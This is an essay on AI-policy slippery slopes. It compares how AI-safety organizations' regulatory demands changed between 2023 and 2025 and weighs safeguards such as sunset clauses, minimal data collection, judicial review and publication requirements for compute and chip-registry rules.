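The largest jump in state power over AI models came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. The department relied on an export statute that Congress had passed for other purposes. This function creep suggests that broad existing powers deserve at least as much suspicion as new, narrow ones.

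What the organizations themselves requested is a separate matter:

| Who asked | Earlier request | Later request | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2023: a six-month pause on training systems stronger than GPT-4, with audits and oversight of compute | 2025: a prohibition on superintelligence until two conditions hold | Stricter |
| MIRI | 2023: its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for himself, wanted an indefinite halt to large training runs | 2025: a draft treaty with a halt, monitoring and a research ban | More detailed, with a research ban |
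| Center for AI Policy | 2024: permits for advanced models from 10^24 FLOP | 2025: private audits above $1 billion of training costs | Milder |
| Encode | 2024: SB 1047 | 2025: SB 53 | Milder |

These four examples are not a representative sample, but the ambitions of the field as a whole have grown. In 2023 most of its policy papers were about registration, reporting and perhaps licences. By 2026 two of its organizations had published detailed plans for an international halt or slowdown.

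### A slope or a change of mind

Volokh's account gives a way to tell these explanations apart. If momentum had carried the organizations from reporting to bans, they should have called for bans after victories, but they mostly did so after defeats. The federal reporting order had been gone for nine months when the Future of Life Institute published its call for a prohibition, and California's law had not yet taken effect. More likely, the organizations called for bans because people came to believe the danger was closer. In Rodriguez and Cox's account of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, he says he does not expect anybody to solve the problem of keeping AI under control in time. Frustration may also have contributed, as Volokh notes that blocking a modest measure sometimes makes a drastic one more likely.

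Some proposals changed little over time. Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine in March 2023 that governments should set a ceiling on training compute, keep lowering it as methods improved, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. The falling ceiling was his stated policy from the start. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* likewise described a deal between the United States and China, enforced with chip tracking and an international registry, before the project published its full plan.

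Organizations that openly state their final goals are being honest, but they also give opponents a reason to resist the early steps. The AI Futures Project wants governments to start now with chip tracking, whistleblower protection and a rule that companies use most of their compute to serve customers. MIRI also presents its milder measures as the first stage of a longer plan. Volokh defends voters who presume against even modest proposals from a group that openly wants something they oppose. Someone who fears MIRI's treaty can reasonably apply that presumption to its request for a chip registry. The presumption is weaker against the Chip Security Act, because most of its supporters want to beat China and would vote against the treaty.

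A slippery slope is also hard to distinguish from a change of belief if the first law helped to change the belief. In 1993 a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, said that restricting cigarette machines would not lead to a total ban on smoking in public places. Her commission later enacted such a ban, as Reason's *Slippery Slope Arguments* records. The first rule may have accustomed people to the second, or they may simply have learned more about passive smoking, or both. Historians of AI policy may face the same problem.

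The organizations' motives matter less to someone deciding how to vote on a chip registry than this dispute suggests. If the organizations have become more frightened, they will ask for a ban whether or not the registry exists, but the registry would make it easier for a government to agree. This cost-lowering slope remains plausible even though the record shows no sign of the momentum that critics predicted.

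### What safeguards would stop

A sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless legislators renew it, is the obvious remedy for rules that tighten and never loosen, but its record is mixed. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent the following year and kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in March 2020. An expiry date also does not address cost, because the chips stay registered and the files stay on the server, so the clause would have to order officials to delete the data as well. Sunset clauses make most sense for emergency powers, where Kemp's worry about governments seeking more control in a crisis is strongest, and for compute thresholds, which legislators ought to revisit every couple of years anyway.

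Collecting less data is a better defence against function creep, because data that was never collected can't be misused. Volokh suggests that a city could buy cameras that are incompatible with face recognition, which would make the second step expensive again. A location check that measures only a chip's distance from a server is limited in a similar way, and so is SecureDNA's encrypted matching. Plan A's promise not to retain data doesn't give the same protection, because the taps would stay in place if a government broke the promise. Controls built into hardware are hard to remove, so it matters a great deal what they can do. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, a 2024 opinion piece, draws a similar lesson from copy protection, which outlasted its purpose and left people unable to preserve works they had a right to keep.

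Requiring a judge's approval would help most where officials want to search, intercept or shut something down. A judge could have reviewed the withdrawal of Anthropic's models within days, which is compatible with the case for fast action. Judges would help less against a falling threshold, because they would have to apply the threshold after others had lowered it. Oregon's experience also shows that a requirement for a court order depends on the law that outranks it, and no law outranks an agreement between two great powers.

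Publication guards against secret expansion. If an agency had to publish every change of threshold, every refused licence and the number of people whose records it had searched, critics could check whether its powers were growing instead of having to predict it. *Total research transparency would be nice* also welcomes the part of Plan A that would make research public, because outsiders could then learn which methods are frightening and stop using them. But published methods also reach anyone training a model in secret, and they reduce the compute needed to make a dangerous one. MIRI would ban the research instead, but outsiders could not then easily check whether officials were right to classify a piece of work as dangerous.

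Volokh suggests a compromise that blocks the second step in advance. Congress could pair a chip registry with a statutory ban on monitoring consumer devices or reading users' conversations, and give anyone affected the right to sue. A later Congress could repeal the ban, but it would have to vote openly to allow what the registry's supporters now say they don't want.
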